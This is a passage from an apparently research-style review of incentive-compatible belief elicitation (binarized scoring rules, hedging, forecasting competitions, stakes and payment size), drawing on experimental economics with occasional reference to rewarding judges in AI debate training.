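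At the end, participants reported the probabilities that they had come first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, for a chance at a $4 prize under the binarized rule. Everyone read that honesty gave the best chance of winning, but only some also saw the chance of winning that each report gave. The table gives the differences between men and women after allowing for performance.

| Difference between men and women | Payments withheld | Payments shown |
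|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of having come first | 15 points | 4 points |
| Share choosing the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| Share choosing the tournament, after also allowing for reported confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

When participants were not shown the payments, the original conclusions held. Men were more confident, and this accounted for almost half of the gender gap in choosing to compete. When participants were shown the payments, the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant and explained none of the gap. Men's beliefs were further from an even spread over the four ranks, so the pull toward the centre changed their reports more.

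This example rests on only 142 people. The difference in confidence between men and women shrank by 11 points when participants saw the payments, but the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 8 points on that figure, so chance alone could have produced it. A separate study of 263 people by Recalde and Vesterlund supports the interpretation. It used the 2007 experiment's simpler question, which pays a bonus for naming one's own rank correctly, and also found that confidence explained part of the gap.

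Danz and colleagues could reproduce the distorted pattern by artificially moving the undistorted reports towards the centre, but they could not recover the undistorted pattern from the distorted reports. A trainer who collects verdicts that debate judges have shaded towards 50% would have the same difficulty, since a report of 50% might come from a judge who believed 50% or from one who believed 80%.

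### Attempts to replicate the result

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias, which also persisted in their robustness checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely. The reanalysis doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way, because it used the same participants' answers.

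A new experiment could answer this, but the one on public record was too small. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to have 140 people at a conference predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, where the true odds are known, and to show half of them the binarized rule's payments. Only eight took part, and the registry entry lists no results.

Danz and colleagues repeated their comparison with the quadratic rule, which pays in money. They tested 60 people online with information about the payments and 60 without. At the off-centre probabilities, 39.2% of reports were false with the information and 25.6% without it, so the harm from showing payments isn't limited to the binarized rule. The 39.2% is lower than the 52.8% under the binarized rule, which is surprising given the early comparisons. But the quadratic experiment was online and the binarized one was in a laboratory, so we can't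 use these two figures to rank the rules.

### Paid and unpaid reports

Showing people the payments can make their reports worse, but older evidence favored paying for accuracy over paying a fixed wage and asking for honesty. *Belief Elicitation: A Horse Race among Truth Serums*, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, compared unpaid reports with five payment methods in a simple two-player game. The researchers checked whether people's probabilities added up, whether they were consistent with the same people's choices, and whether they predicted what the other players did. Danz and colleagues count it among several studies in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones.

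More recent experiments with known probabilities give less support for incentive payments. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and the lottery swap, in which the judge states how high a lottery's chance of winning must be before they prefer it to a bet on the claim. Average accuracy was the same under all three methods, although they differed in how often people answered exactly 50%.

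Five years later, two of the same researchers and a colleague again tested the two payment methods against unpaid reports, and their results were less favorable to the binarized rule (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*). Both methods took participants more time and effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than offering no reward for accuracy. The lottery swap also reduced accuracy, but by less.

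According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the research network's blog, people who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the lottery swap, but not under the binarized rule. People who found the swap difficult often put in more effort, which improved their answers, but this benefit did not appear under the binarized rule. A researcher therefore can't expect to fix the binarized rule's problems just by hiring judges who are better at reasoning about probabilities, although such judges might do well with the swap.

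Some experimental evidence also supports Healy's theoretical case for presenting the swap as a list of choices, in which no row requires the judge to combine two chances. Danz and colleagues report that Holt and Smith's version of the swap did better than the quadratic rule in a similar urn task. But Holt and Smith showed participants a table of payments under the quadratic rule and did not explain how each report under the swap affected the chance of winning, so part of the swap's advantage might come from participants knowing less about its incentives.

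Unpaid reports do well in these experiments partly because participants gain nothing by lying, for example by saying that an urn is 60% likely to be red when they know it is 80%. The recent comparisons show that payment isn't needed to get honest answers from people with no motive to misreport, and that a complicated payment can do harm. They can't show that an unpaid judge would stay honest in a long and tiring debate, or when a friend's business depended on the verdict.

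### Telling judges only that honesty pays best

A researcher can keep the binarized rule but tell judges only that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning. The No Information group, which was told only this, made about half as many false reports as the Information group. The statement is true for everyone who prefers better odds of the prize. Pęski and Stewart expect a truthful assurance like this to discourage people from trying to gain by misreporting, even when they can't easily work out whether misreporting would help them.

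Danz and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that used the binarized rule and found that researchers gave participants numerical information about the payments in about 70% of them and at least two examples in 62%. Two examples are enough to show participants how much a report closer to 50% raises their chance of winning the prize if the less likely outcome occurs.

Even so, Danz and colleagues are uneasy about withholding the details, which they call "somewhat perverse", because a proper rule is meant to make people want to tell the truth once they understand their incentives. If judges never learn what a misreport would cost them, the formula can't motivate them to be honest. They are honest because they trust the researcher or are willing to follow a simple instruction. A researcher who made the same announcement and then paid everyone the same amount might get equally good reports, at least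 until people found out. None of the versions tested this.

Trust was easy to obtain in the laboratory. The 60 participants in the No Information group could ask for the exact payment rule at the end, and only one did. A student in a session of about an hour has little reason to investigate, but someone who judges debates for months can compare payments with colleagues and has more to gain from finding a pattern.

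The Description version is a compromise in which participants read how the rule uses two random numbers to decide who wins, but never saw the resulting chances, either on the slider or after the round. 24.5% of their reports were false, not significantly more than in the No Information group, and there was no significant pull towards the centre. A judge who wants to calculate the chances can do so, so this version relies less on trust. It probably doesn't rely much on understanding either, since 77% of this group said they understood how the experimenters would calculate their pay, but so did 72% of the No Information group, who had never read a description of the calculation.

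Withholding details of the payments also doesn't remove every distortion. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) followed the advice of Danz and colleagues and gave people no figures on how their reports affected their chances of winning the prize. He asked 101 participants about their performance in groups of four, where on average one person in four must come first. Those who were asked only for the chance of coming first or not gave first place an average of 38%. Those who divided 100% among all four ranks gave it an average of 22%. The incentives were identical, so the 16-point difference came from the wording of the question.

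Zihlmann's explanation is that people who are unsure lean on a default that gives each option in the question an equal probability, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. If a report is a weighted average of the belief and the default, the default's weight is the 16-point difference in reports divided by the 25-point difference in defaults, or 0.64. The average belief that fits both groups is then about 17%, which would mean participants were underconfident rather than overconfident. This correction assumes that the form of the question changes neither the belief nor the weight, and it recovers an average, not any one person's belief.

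On this account, a judge can try to be honest and still report a probability too close to 50%. No payment rule that rewards honesty can fully correct that, because the judge isn't trying to misreport. If the account is right, reports from debates with two candidate answers also aren't directly comparable with reports from debates with four.

As an alternative, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. Instead of giving a number, a judge could say whether a claim is more or less than 70% likely, or choose one of a few wide ranges. The researcher can then make the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong choice much larger than the small loss from moving a slider by ten points. A debate trainer who did this could not distinguish a judge who is 75% sure from one who is 95% sure, unless the trainer asked about several thresholds in turn.

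## What happens when the judge has other money or a ranking at stake?

Even the binarized rule can fail if the judge has other money that depends on whether the claim is true, because the prize may then be worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. Suppose a judge owns shares in a company and judges a claim about its product. They will have $1,000 if the claim is true and $640 if it is false. With square-root utility, an $8 prize adds about 0.126 to their utility in the first case and 0.158 in the second, so they would rather win the prize if the claim is false.

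### A stake in the answer

Let v₁ be the utility that the prize adds if the claim is true, and v₀ the utility it adds if the claim is false. Under the binarized Brier rule, the judge chooses the report r that maximises

p·v₁·[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·v₀·[1 − r²].

The slope of this expression is 2p·v₁(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)·v₀·r, and setting it to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀.

The odds the judge reports equal the odds they believe multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value in the two outcomes. Tsakas (2021) proves in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that the same formula holds for every proper binarized rule.

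For the shareholder, the ratio is about 0.8. A belief of 50% has odds of 1, so the shareholder reports odds of 0.8, which is a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%. A belief of 90% becomes a report of 88%. If a trainer sets the debaters' rewards by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probabilities, the shares shift the gap between the rewards by 0.32 in favour of the debater who argues that the claim is false, whatever the judge believes. Risk aversion shrinks the gap instead of shifting it towards one side.

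Kadane and Winkler analysed this problem in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as the chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. Their no-stake condition is that the judge has nothing else to gain or lose from whether the claim is true. When it holds, paying in lotteries elicits the judge's belief, but a scoring rule that pays a risk-averse judge in money does so only as the payments approach zero. A risk-neutral judge does best by reporting honestly under both methods, even with a stake.

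Small payments don't make a risk-averse judge who has a stake report honestly. However small the prize, the shareholder still values an extra dollar 0.8 times as much when holding $1,000 as when holding $640.

Kadane and Winkler found particularly extreme distortions in an example with a market in equilibrium. The odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose anyone can pay $0.60 for a contract that pays $1 if the claim is true. A risk-averse judge who believes 70% buys contracts until one more is no longer worthwhile. That contract would gain them $0.40 with probability 70% and lose them $0.60 with probability 30%, so an extra dollar must be worth (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.7 × 0.4) = 0.64 times as much to them if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the belief's odds of 2.33 by 0.64 gives 1.5, which is a report of 60%. Every other risk-averse judge who has traded as much as they want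 will also report 60%, so a researcher who pays them small prizes learns the market price and nothing about their beliefs.

Stakes can also be emotional. Democrats and Republicans usually report very different probabilities that a given candidate will win, and Tsakas points out that their actual beliefs may be closer than their reports. But under the formula, hoping for an outcome doesn't by itself distort a report. The pleasure of seeing one's candidate win is the same with or without the prize, so it cancels out of v₁. The hope matters only if the candidate's victory changes how much the prize is worth. Some people may also enjoy declaring support for their side. That benefit comes from the report itself, so it would need a separate term in the calculation.

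### Testing for a misreport

Tsakas proposes a test for whether a stake has distorted a report and in which direction, though not by how much. The researcher needs an action that everyone knows would make the event more likely and that the judge doesn't care about for any other reason. For an election, this could be a $10,000 donation to the Democratic campaign. After the judge reports the probability that the Democrat will win, the researcher offers the judge a choice between two coin tosses.

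| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | The judge gets $10,000 and so does the campaign | Nobody gets anything |
| Option B | Only the judge gets $10,000 | Only the campaign gets $10,000 |

Both options give the judge a 50% chance of the money and the campaign a 50% chance of the donation, but under option A the judge gets the money only when the donation has made a Democratic win more likely. A judge who prefers A must therefore value the money more if the Democrat wins, which by the odds formula means they reported too high a probability. A judge who prefers B reported too low a probability, and one who reported honestly is indifferent.

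The difference between the options may be too small for people to notice. It equals half the increase in the probability of a win, multiplied by the difference in the prize's value. If the action raises the probability by one percentage point and the prize is worth $8 in one outcome and $6.40 in the other, picking the wrong option costs less than a cent. An honest judge also has to pick one of the options, and the researcher can't tell whether that choice reflects a slight preference.

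Tsakas's examples are future events, such as an election, a bankruptcy or a journal's decision on a paper. Many debates concern settled facts, such as whether a proof contains an error, which no donation can change. Tsakas considers using evidence instead of an action, but the researcher would have to know the judge's belief in advance to design evidence with exactly a 50% chance of favouring each answer. For settled questions, it is simpler to ask judges about their stakes and give the debate to someone who has none.

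### Ten reports that rest on one premise

The researcher's own payments can give a judge a stake in a claim. Suppose an argument has ten subclaims that are all true if a certain premise is true and all false if it isn't. If the researcher pays up to $1 for each subclaim, the judge faces one bet of up to $10, though the researcher might think of it as ten small bets.

A judge with exponential utility might believe the premise is 75% likely and value a 50% chance of $10 at $3.80 (θ = 0.1 per dollar). If the researcher paid the Brier score on only one subclaim, up to $1, the judge would report 74%. If the researcher paid for all ten this way, the judge's best report on each would be 68%, the same as for a single claim that pays up to $10.

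Binarizing each payment separately hardly helps. If the judge can win a $1 prize on each subclaim, they expect to win more prizes if the premise is true, so each prize is worth less to them in that case. The best report is again about 68%.

Under simpler schemes, the judge can guarantee a fixed total. If each correct answer earns a $1 bonus, the judge can call five subclaims true and five false and collect $5 whatever happens. The Brier rule discourages such contradictory answers, because shading all ten reports by the same amount reduces the risk at a lower cost. This hedging is harder to detect, since ten consistent reports of 68% look like honest reports from a judge who believes 68%.

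### Paying for one report chosen at random

The usual remedy is to collect all ten reports and pay for only one, drawn at random, with a larger payment to make up for each report's smaller chance of being paid. A good result on one subclaim then can't compensate for a bad result on another, because the judge never receives both payments.

The table gives the best report for the same judge under four schemes, each with a maximum total payment of $10. The judge believes each subclaim is 75% likely.

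| Payment | Unrelated subclaims | Subclaims that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score in money on all ten, up to $1 each | 74% | 68% |
| Binarized rule on all ten, with a $1 prize each | 75% | 68% |
| Brier score in money on one random report, up to $10 | 68% | 68% |
| Binarized rule on one random report, with a $10 prize | 75% | 75% |

Only the last scheme makes honesty the best choice in both cases. Random selection prevents hedging across reports, but the judge still faces the risk in the one report that counts. With money payments and unrelated subclaims, random selection makes the distortion worse because the whole $10 depends on one report. Binarizing the payment removes this distortion, because the judge can win only one prize and each report adds its own share to the chance of winning it.

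Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) give the general theory in *Incentives in Experiments*. They assume only monotonicity, which here means that the judge prefers a package that pays better under some draws and no worse under any other. Under this assumption, paying for one randomly chosen task is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme. Paying for every task requires a different condition, "no complementarities at the top". Roughly, the choices that are best one at a time must also be best together. In a binarized scheme, a risk-averse judge prefers to report honestly on any one of the ten linked subclaims but not on all ten at once, which violates this condition.

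Monotonicity can fail in practice, depending partly on how the researcher presents the tasks. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy found that paying for one random choice was not incentive compatible when people saw all their choices in a list, but was when the choices were shuffled and each appeared on its own screen. This suggests showing a judge the subclaims one at a time. It also weakens the case for eliciting a probability through a visible list of choices between a bet and a lottery, since that method pays for one random row. However, people's choices contradicted one another more often on separate screens.

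Random selection also doesn't offset stakes outside the researcher's payments. The shareholder still reports 44% when they believe 50%, no matter how many other reports could have been drawn.

### Do people hedge when they can?

In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people notice opportunities to hedge. They paid some participants for both their decisions and their guesses, which made hedging possible, and paid others for only one of the two, chosen at random. They doubled the value of each point in the second group to keep the average payment similar.

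The first experiment used a game of trust with 60 students in London. The first player could end the game with 10 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose between an even split of 14 points each and keeping 17 while the first player got 7. Participants also guessed how many of the nine other people in their session would choose the even split, and earned up to 15 points under the quadratic rule. Someone who trusted could insure themselves against a selfish second player by guessing that few others would choose the even split.

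Nobody appeared to hedge. When hedging was possible, 16 of 30 participants trusted, and they guessed on average that 6.13 of the others would be generous. When it wasn't possible, 17 of 30 trusted, and their average guess was 6.18. No participant mentioned hedging in a questionnaire afterwards. About a quarter of those who could hedge said they had made a less extreme guess to reduce the risk within the guessing task, so they disliked risk but didn't see the connection between the tasks. People with ordinary levels of risk aversion also had little to gain from hedging.

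Blanco and colleagues then made the opportunity to hedge as obvious as they could. In Copenhagen, 114 students each chose X or Y and earned about 15 points if their partner chose the other letter and nothing otherwise. They also guessed their partner's choice and earned up to 15 points for a confident correct guess. A student who chose X and confidently guessed that the partner would also choose X was certain to succeed in exactly one of the two tasks.

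| | Both tasks paid | One random task paid |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 74 |
| Chose the combination that hedges | 13 (32.5%) | 12 (16.2%) |
| Explained the hedging opportunity in the questionnaire | 15 (37.5%) | 2 (2.7%) |

The difference in choices is borderline significant (p = 0.058 or 0.048, depending on the test), but the participants' explanations leave little doubt that some of them hedged. Eleven of the 13 apparent hedgers in the first group described doing so. Others saw the opportunity but turned it down, either because they preferred the gamble or because they expected their partner to hedge and chose the best reply. Hedging opportunities can therefore change the answers of people who don't hedge themselves.

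Some participants hedged even when only one task counted. They aimed to be right in exactly one task, which guaranteed them a 50% chance of a payment whatever their partner did. Anyone who thinks one letter is clearly more likely can do better than 50%, but the guarantee may appeal to people who distrust their own probability estimate. Blanco and colleagues suggest this dislike of uncertain odds as an explanation but didn't measure it.

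A further version with 28 people added a safe guess that paid a fixed amount. Hedging almost disappeared, because many people took the safe guess even though the hedge was better. A report of 50% is a similarly safe option under the Brier and binarized rules, so debate judges may report 50% on individual subclaims before they discover how to hedge across several. Armantier and Treich have since tested stakes and hedging with proper scoring rules, and also varied the size of the payment.

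### Prizes for the best judge

Researchers often prefer one large prize to many small payments because it attracts more attention and is easier to administer. A leaderboard, like the one Michael and colleagues used for debate judges, similarly rewards top performers with prestige. But trying to beat the other judges is not the same as trying to get a high score.

Suppose two judges both believe that a claim is 60% likely, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If the rival reports 60%, a judge who also reports 60% ties and has a 50% chance of winning the prize on a coin toss. A judge who reports 61% has a 60% chance of winning, because any lead is enough and the higher report scores better whenever the claim is true. The rival can report 62% for the same reason, and the two can keep raising their reports until both report 100%. Neither then gains by reporting less, since a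 lower report wins only if the claim is false, which both think is 40% likely.

With more competitors, the incentive can instead favor a lower report. If nine judges report 100%, a tenth who joins them has a 10% chance of the prize, but any lower report has a 40% chance of winning outright. The judge's report then depends on what the others are likely to report, so the researcher learns little about the judge's belief.

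Most judges probably care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two such forecasters and found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Even a tiny bonus for winning is enough to encourage exaggeration. If the Brier rule pays up to $1, reporting 61% instead of 60% costs a hundredth of a cent on average. If it also raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, a one-cent bonus makes that increase worth a tenth of a cent.

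Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A trainer who saw overconfident reports on a leaderboard might retrain the forecasters when the ranking caused the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct competitive reports for exaggeration, but doing so requires a model of how much the forecasters care about winning.

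Real competitors do reason strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. He spent part of his effort predicting the other entrants instead of the games, though this may have been a sensible way to win.

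### Forecasting platforms

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, estimated how much a forecaster can gain from misreporting. They simulated a forecaster who knows the true probability distribution for every question, competing against 30 others in a five-question tournament under the scoring rule of the Metaculus forecasting site. With honest forecasts, the forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

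These gains may be slightly too high, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best result from many simulated distortions, each with some random error. They found that the benefit of distorting a single question became much smaller after about ten questions. A leaderboard covering hundreds of debates should therefore distort reports less than a weekly prize for the best of five.

Ranking people by average score also gives them a reason to avoid uncertain questions when they can choose which ones to answer. A forecaster with an average squared error of 0.16 can expect to worsen that average by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Debate judges who could choose their debates would likewise have a reason to avoid closely balanced ones. Competition also discourages people from sharing information. One of the top ten forecasters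 on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time after realising that sharing was against their own interests.

A platform can also undermine a proper rule's incentive for honesty by the way it averages scores. Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days that a question stayed open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens in exactly two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%, for those two weeks. Sempere and Lawsen propose weighting each day by the question's planned length. The same error could arise in debate if a trainer averaged a judge's score over all the speeches in a debate,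 and debates tended to end early when one particular answer was right.

### A lottery that restores honesty

A contest that chooses its winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly the best choice. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by noting that such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a judge has infinitely many possible reports. Some different reports must therefore lead to the same results, and a judge whose honest report is one of them has no reason to prefer it to the others.

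Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding the prize by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, but they don't specify exactly how the tickets should depend on the score. Giving tickets in proportion to each judge's score doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy. If two judges believe 80% and one reports it honestly, the other does best under the Brier rule by reporting about 70%. Both scores are low when the claim is false, so an extra hundredth of a point then increases a judge's share of the tickets by more than it would if the claim were true.

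Witkowski and colleagues solve this by subtracting scores instead of dividing them. The idea comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who paid each forecaster according to how far their score was above or below the average of the others. In the lottery version, with n judges and scores between 0 and 1, each judge's chance of winning is

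1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A judge can't change the other scores, so they can improve their own chance only by raising their expected score, and under a proper rule the honest report gives the highest expected score. For example, if one of the two judges who believe 60% reports 60%, the other has a 50% chance of winning by doing the same. Reporting 61% gives a chance of 50.4% if the claim is true and 49.4% if it is false, which averages slightly less than 50%. Risk aversion doesn't matter because there is only one prize.

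The lottery rewards honest reports, but its incentives are weaker and its winner is less likely to be the best judge. With 30 judges, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers a judge's chance of winning by only a thirtieth of a percentage point, an expected loss of ten cents on a $300 prize. With n judges, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect judge among 30 wins at most one time in 15. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reports picks the better judge more reliably when there are two judges and one claim.

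With many claims, researchers can do better by holding a separate lottery for each claim and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of claims grows, the most accurate judge's chance of winning approaches 1. But honesty is guaranteed only if the judges consider the claims independent, so that learning the answer to one wouldn't change a judge's belief about another, or about how the other judges did on it. Ten subclaims that rest on one premise are not independent. For linked claims, researchers can draw one claim at random and hold a lottery only on that one. Honesty is then still the best choice, but a judge's chance of winning is again limited to 2/n.

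Both lotteries are designed for judges who care only about winning the prize. If the researcher also publishes a ranking by score, judges who want to come top still have a reason to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, but accept that the prize might then have to be larger to make up for the lost prestige.

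## How large should the payment be, and does it buy effort as well as honesty?

Under the binarized Brier rule, misreporting by ten percentage points lowers a judge's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth eight cents when the prize is $8. In the urn experiment of Danz and colleagues, the same misreport cost participants about half a cent on average, because the experimenters paid for only two of each person's thirty reports.

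With a prize of M dollars, a forecaster who reports a probability that differs from their belief by d earns M × d² less on average than they would by reporting honestly. Because the difference is squared, a small misreport costs them little.

| Prize | Cost of a 5-point misreport | Cost of a 10-point misreport | Cost of a 20-point misreport | Average pay for always reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
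| $8 | 2 cents | 8 cents | 32 cents | $6 |
| $100 | 25 cents | $1 | $4 | $75 |
| $1,000 | $2.50 | $10 | $40 | $750 |

Under the Brier rule, a researcher has to offer a $100 prize to make a ten-point misreport cost a judge a dollar on average, and a judge who answers 50% to every question still wins the prize three-quarters of the time. No other formula can strengthen the incentive for every belief, because the Brier rule already gives the strongest guaranteed incentive for a fixed prize.

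### When larger payments increase shading

For a risk-neutral judge, multiplying every payment by ten makes each misreport ten times as costly and keeps the honest report best. The same is true of a larger prize under the binarized rule, for anyone who prefers better odds of winning. But if a proper rule pays a risk-averse judge in money, a larger payment can move their best report further from their belief.

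Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, show that the effect of scaling up the payments depends on relative risk aversion, defined as −x·u″(x)/u′(x) for a payment x and utility function u. It roughly measures how much a person dislikes risking a given percentage of the payment. If relative risk aversion stays constant as payments grow, the report doesn't change. If it rises, the report moves towards 50%, and if it falls, the report moves towards the person's belief. This holds for every proper rule whose two payments are equal at a report of 50%.

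A larger scale has two opposing effects. It makes the judge richer whatever happens, which usually makes a given risk easier to bear, but it widens the gap between the payments for the two outcomes. With square-root utility these effects cancel, so a judge who believes 75% reports 69.4% under the Brier rule whether the maximum payment is $1 or $1,000. With exponential utility the wider gap matters more. A judge with θ = 0.1 per dollar who believes 75% reports 74% when the maximum is $1, 68% when it is $10 and 55% when it is $100.

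Researchers often keep payments small to limit this problem. If a judge thinks of the payment as an addition to their savings, their report approaches their belief as the payment approaches zero. But Armantier and Treich point out that reducing the payment to an amount still well above zero can make shading worse if relative risk aversion falls as payments grow over that range.

### Ten times the pay

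In 2009, Armantier and Treich tested their theory with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They chose the location partly because the exchange rate let them offer large rewards. In the control group, the quadratic rule paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. In the high-pay group, it paid up to 40,000 francs, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary.

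Each participant considered 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice. For each event, they chose one of 149 numbered rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The instructions never mentioned probabilities, but each row corresponded to a probability report under the quadratic rule. Row 75 was equivalent to 50% and paid the same either way. At the end, the experimenter drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone for the row they had chosen for that event.

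The events came in three sets of ten, and each set had the same probabilities, from 3% to 90%. The table shows approximate reports for the simplest set, calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the data.

| Group | Maximum payment from the rule (francs) | Other money (francs) | Report when the true probability is 15% | Report when it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4,000 | None | 23% | 84% |
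| High pay | 40,000 | None | 40% | 67% |
| Hypothetical pay | 40,000, imaginary | Fixed fee of 3,000 | 18% | 88% |
| Small stake | 4,000 | 2,000 if the event happens | 25% | 79% |
| Large stake | 4,000 | 8,000 if the event happens | 26% | 74% |
| Bet that doubles | 4,000 | 2,000 to keep or bet | 30% | 78% |
| Bet that quadruples | 4,000 | 2,000 to keep or bet | 27% | 73% |

Raising the pay tenfold made the reports much less accurate. Near 50%, a ten-point increase in the true probability raised the report by about seven points in the control group and three in the high-pay group. If a trainer set debaters' rewards by the base-2 logarithm of these reports, the gap between the rewards at a true probability of 90% would be 2.4 with the control group's reports and 1.0 with the high-pay group's, compared with 3.2 with honest reports.

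The least distorted reports came from people who only imagined the payments. In the simplest set, an honest participant would have chosen a row equivalent to less than 7% or more than 93% twice, for the events with probabilities of 3% and 5%. The group with imagined payments chose such rows 2.1 times on average, the control group 1.1 times, and the high-pay group almost never.

Armantier and Treich conclude that their participants' relative risk aversion rose with the size of the payment, as Andersen and colleagues had found. Both experiments paid in money, so they don't show whether a larger prize under the binarized rule would cause similar shading.

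### Adding a stake or a bet

In the stake groups, participants received a bonus if the event happened, which should lead a risk-averse person to report a lower probability.

But a stake doesn't always make reports less accurate. Suppose the rule pays at most $1, the judge gets a $0.50 bonus if the event happens, and they believe it is 25% likely. An honest report pays about $0.44 if the event happens and $0.94 if it doesn't. The bonus makes the totals equal, so the judge has no risk left to reduce and reports honestly. Judges report too low a probability if their belief is above 25% and too high a probability if it is below. If the bonus is twice the maximum payment, reports should be too low for every belief between 0% and 100%.

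The participants' reports moved in the predicted direction, but not as far as predicted. In the small-stake group, the fitted curve matched the true probability at about 43%, not the predicted 25%. In the large-stake group, it matched at 39%, although the theory predicted that reports would be too low at every probability. Both bonuses mainly lowered reports about likely events.

The betting groups could stake up to 2,000 francs on the event happening. They received either two or four times the stake if it happened and lost the stake if it didn't. If a winning bet earns a profit of k times the stake, the theory predicts that everyone who bets some but not all of the money will report 1/(1 + k), whatever they believe. That is 50% for the bet that doubles the stake and 25% for the bet that quadruples it. These reports reflect the betting odds, just as risk-averse traders in a market report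 its price.

Participants exploited this opportunity only partly. They bet more on likely events, and they reported lower probabilities for those events than the control group did, so the scoring rule partly insured their bets. But their reports still rose with the true probability, whereas the theory predicted that reports would stay constant over a range of probabilities. Also contrary to the theory, they bet some money on very unlikely events and did not bet all of it on very likely ones.

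### Do larger payments reduce mistakes?

Someone can shade their reports and still think carefully about which events are more likely. Armantier and Treich counted how often people ranked two events with neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order, such as by reporting a higher probability for a 5% event than for a 15% event.

| Group | Wrongly ordered pairs, simplest events | Wrongly ordered pairs, hardest events |
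|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical pay | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Control | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| High pay | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each set had nine such pairs. People made fewer mistakes when the payments were real rather than imaginary, but multiplying the real payments by ten reduced mistakes only slightly further, and that improvement could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect caution rather than better thinking, since someone who chooses row 75 for every event never puts two events in the wrong order.

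Question difficulty affected the number of mistakes more than the tenfold increase in pay did. In the simplest set, the dice gave a number from 1 to 100, and an event was a range such as 1 to 25. In the hardest set, participants had to work out the chance that the sum of the dice would fall in a range. Both paid groups averaged over half a wrongly ordered pair more on the hardest set than on the simplest. A researcher with a fixed budget might therefore reduce mistakes more by presenting the evidence clearly than by raising the prize.

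Reports about the harder events were also closer to 50%, even though the true probabilities were the same. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat odds they find hard to calculate as uncertain, and that they dislike uncertain odds. Calibrating the correction method of Offerman and colleagues on simple dice problems could therefore underestimate how much the same person shades their reports toward 50% after a complicated debate.

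Armantier and Treich suggest using hypothetical payments if a researcher will accept noisier reports in exchange for less bias. A debate trainer might accept that trade, because random errors tend to average out over many debates, whereas a bias towards 50% does not. But the participants who rolled dice had no long transcript to read. Without a financial incentive, a debate judge might report honestly but not read the whole transcript.

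### The value of reading closely

The incentive for effort is the judge's expected payment if they get the information minus their expected payment if they don't. Let p be the judge's belief before getting the information and q their belief afterwards, which they can't predict. If G(p) is the expected payment for an honest report of p, this incentive is the average of G(q) minus G(p). Under a proper rule, it is never negative, but it can be very small.

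For the Brier rule with a maximum payment of $1, G(p) = 1 − p + p². The average of q must equal p, because a judge who expected the evidence to raise their belief should already have raised it. The incentive for effort is therefore the average of q² minus p², which is the variance of the belief after reading, so reading adds to the judge's expected payment only to the extent that it might change their belief.

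Suppose a judge starts at 50% and can skim a debate in five minutes, which will move them to 70% or 30%. If the maximum payment is $1, skimming raises their expected payment from $0.75 to $0.79. At 70%, they can read closely for another 25 minutes, with a three-quarters chance of moving to 90% and a one-quarter chance of moving to 10%. That raises their expected payment to $0.91. If the maximum is $8 instead, the first five minutes are worth 32 cents and the next 25 minutes are worth 96 cents, or about $2.30 an hour.

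### The best rule for one decision to read

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that maximises the incentive for effort when every payment must lie between $0 and $1. Their judge is risk neutral and decides only whether to get the information. They came to the problem through peer grading, where students learn from reviewing each other's work only if they put in some effort.

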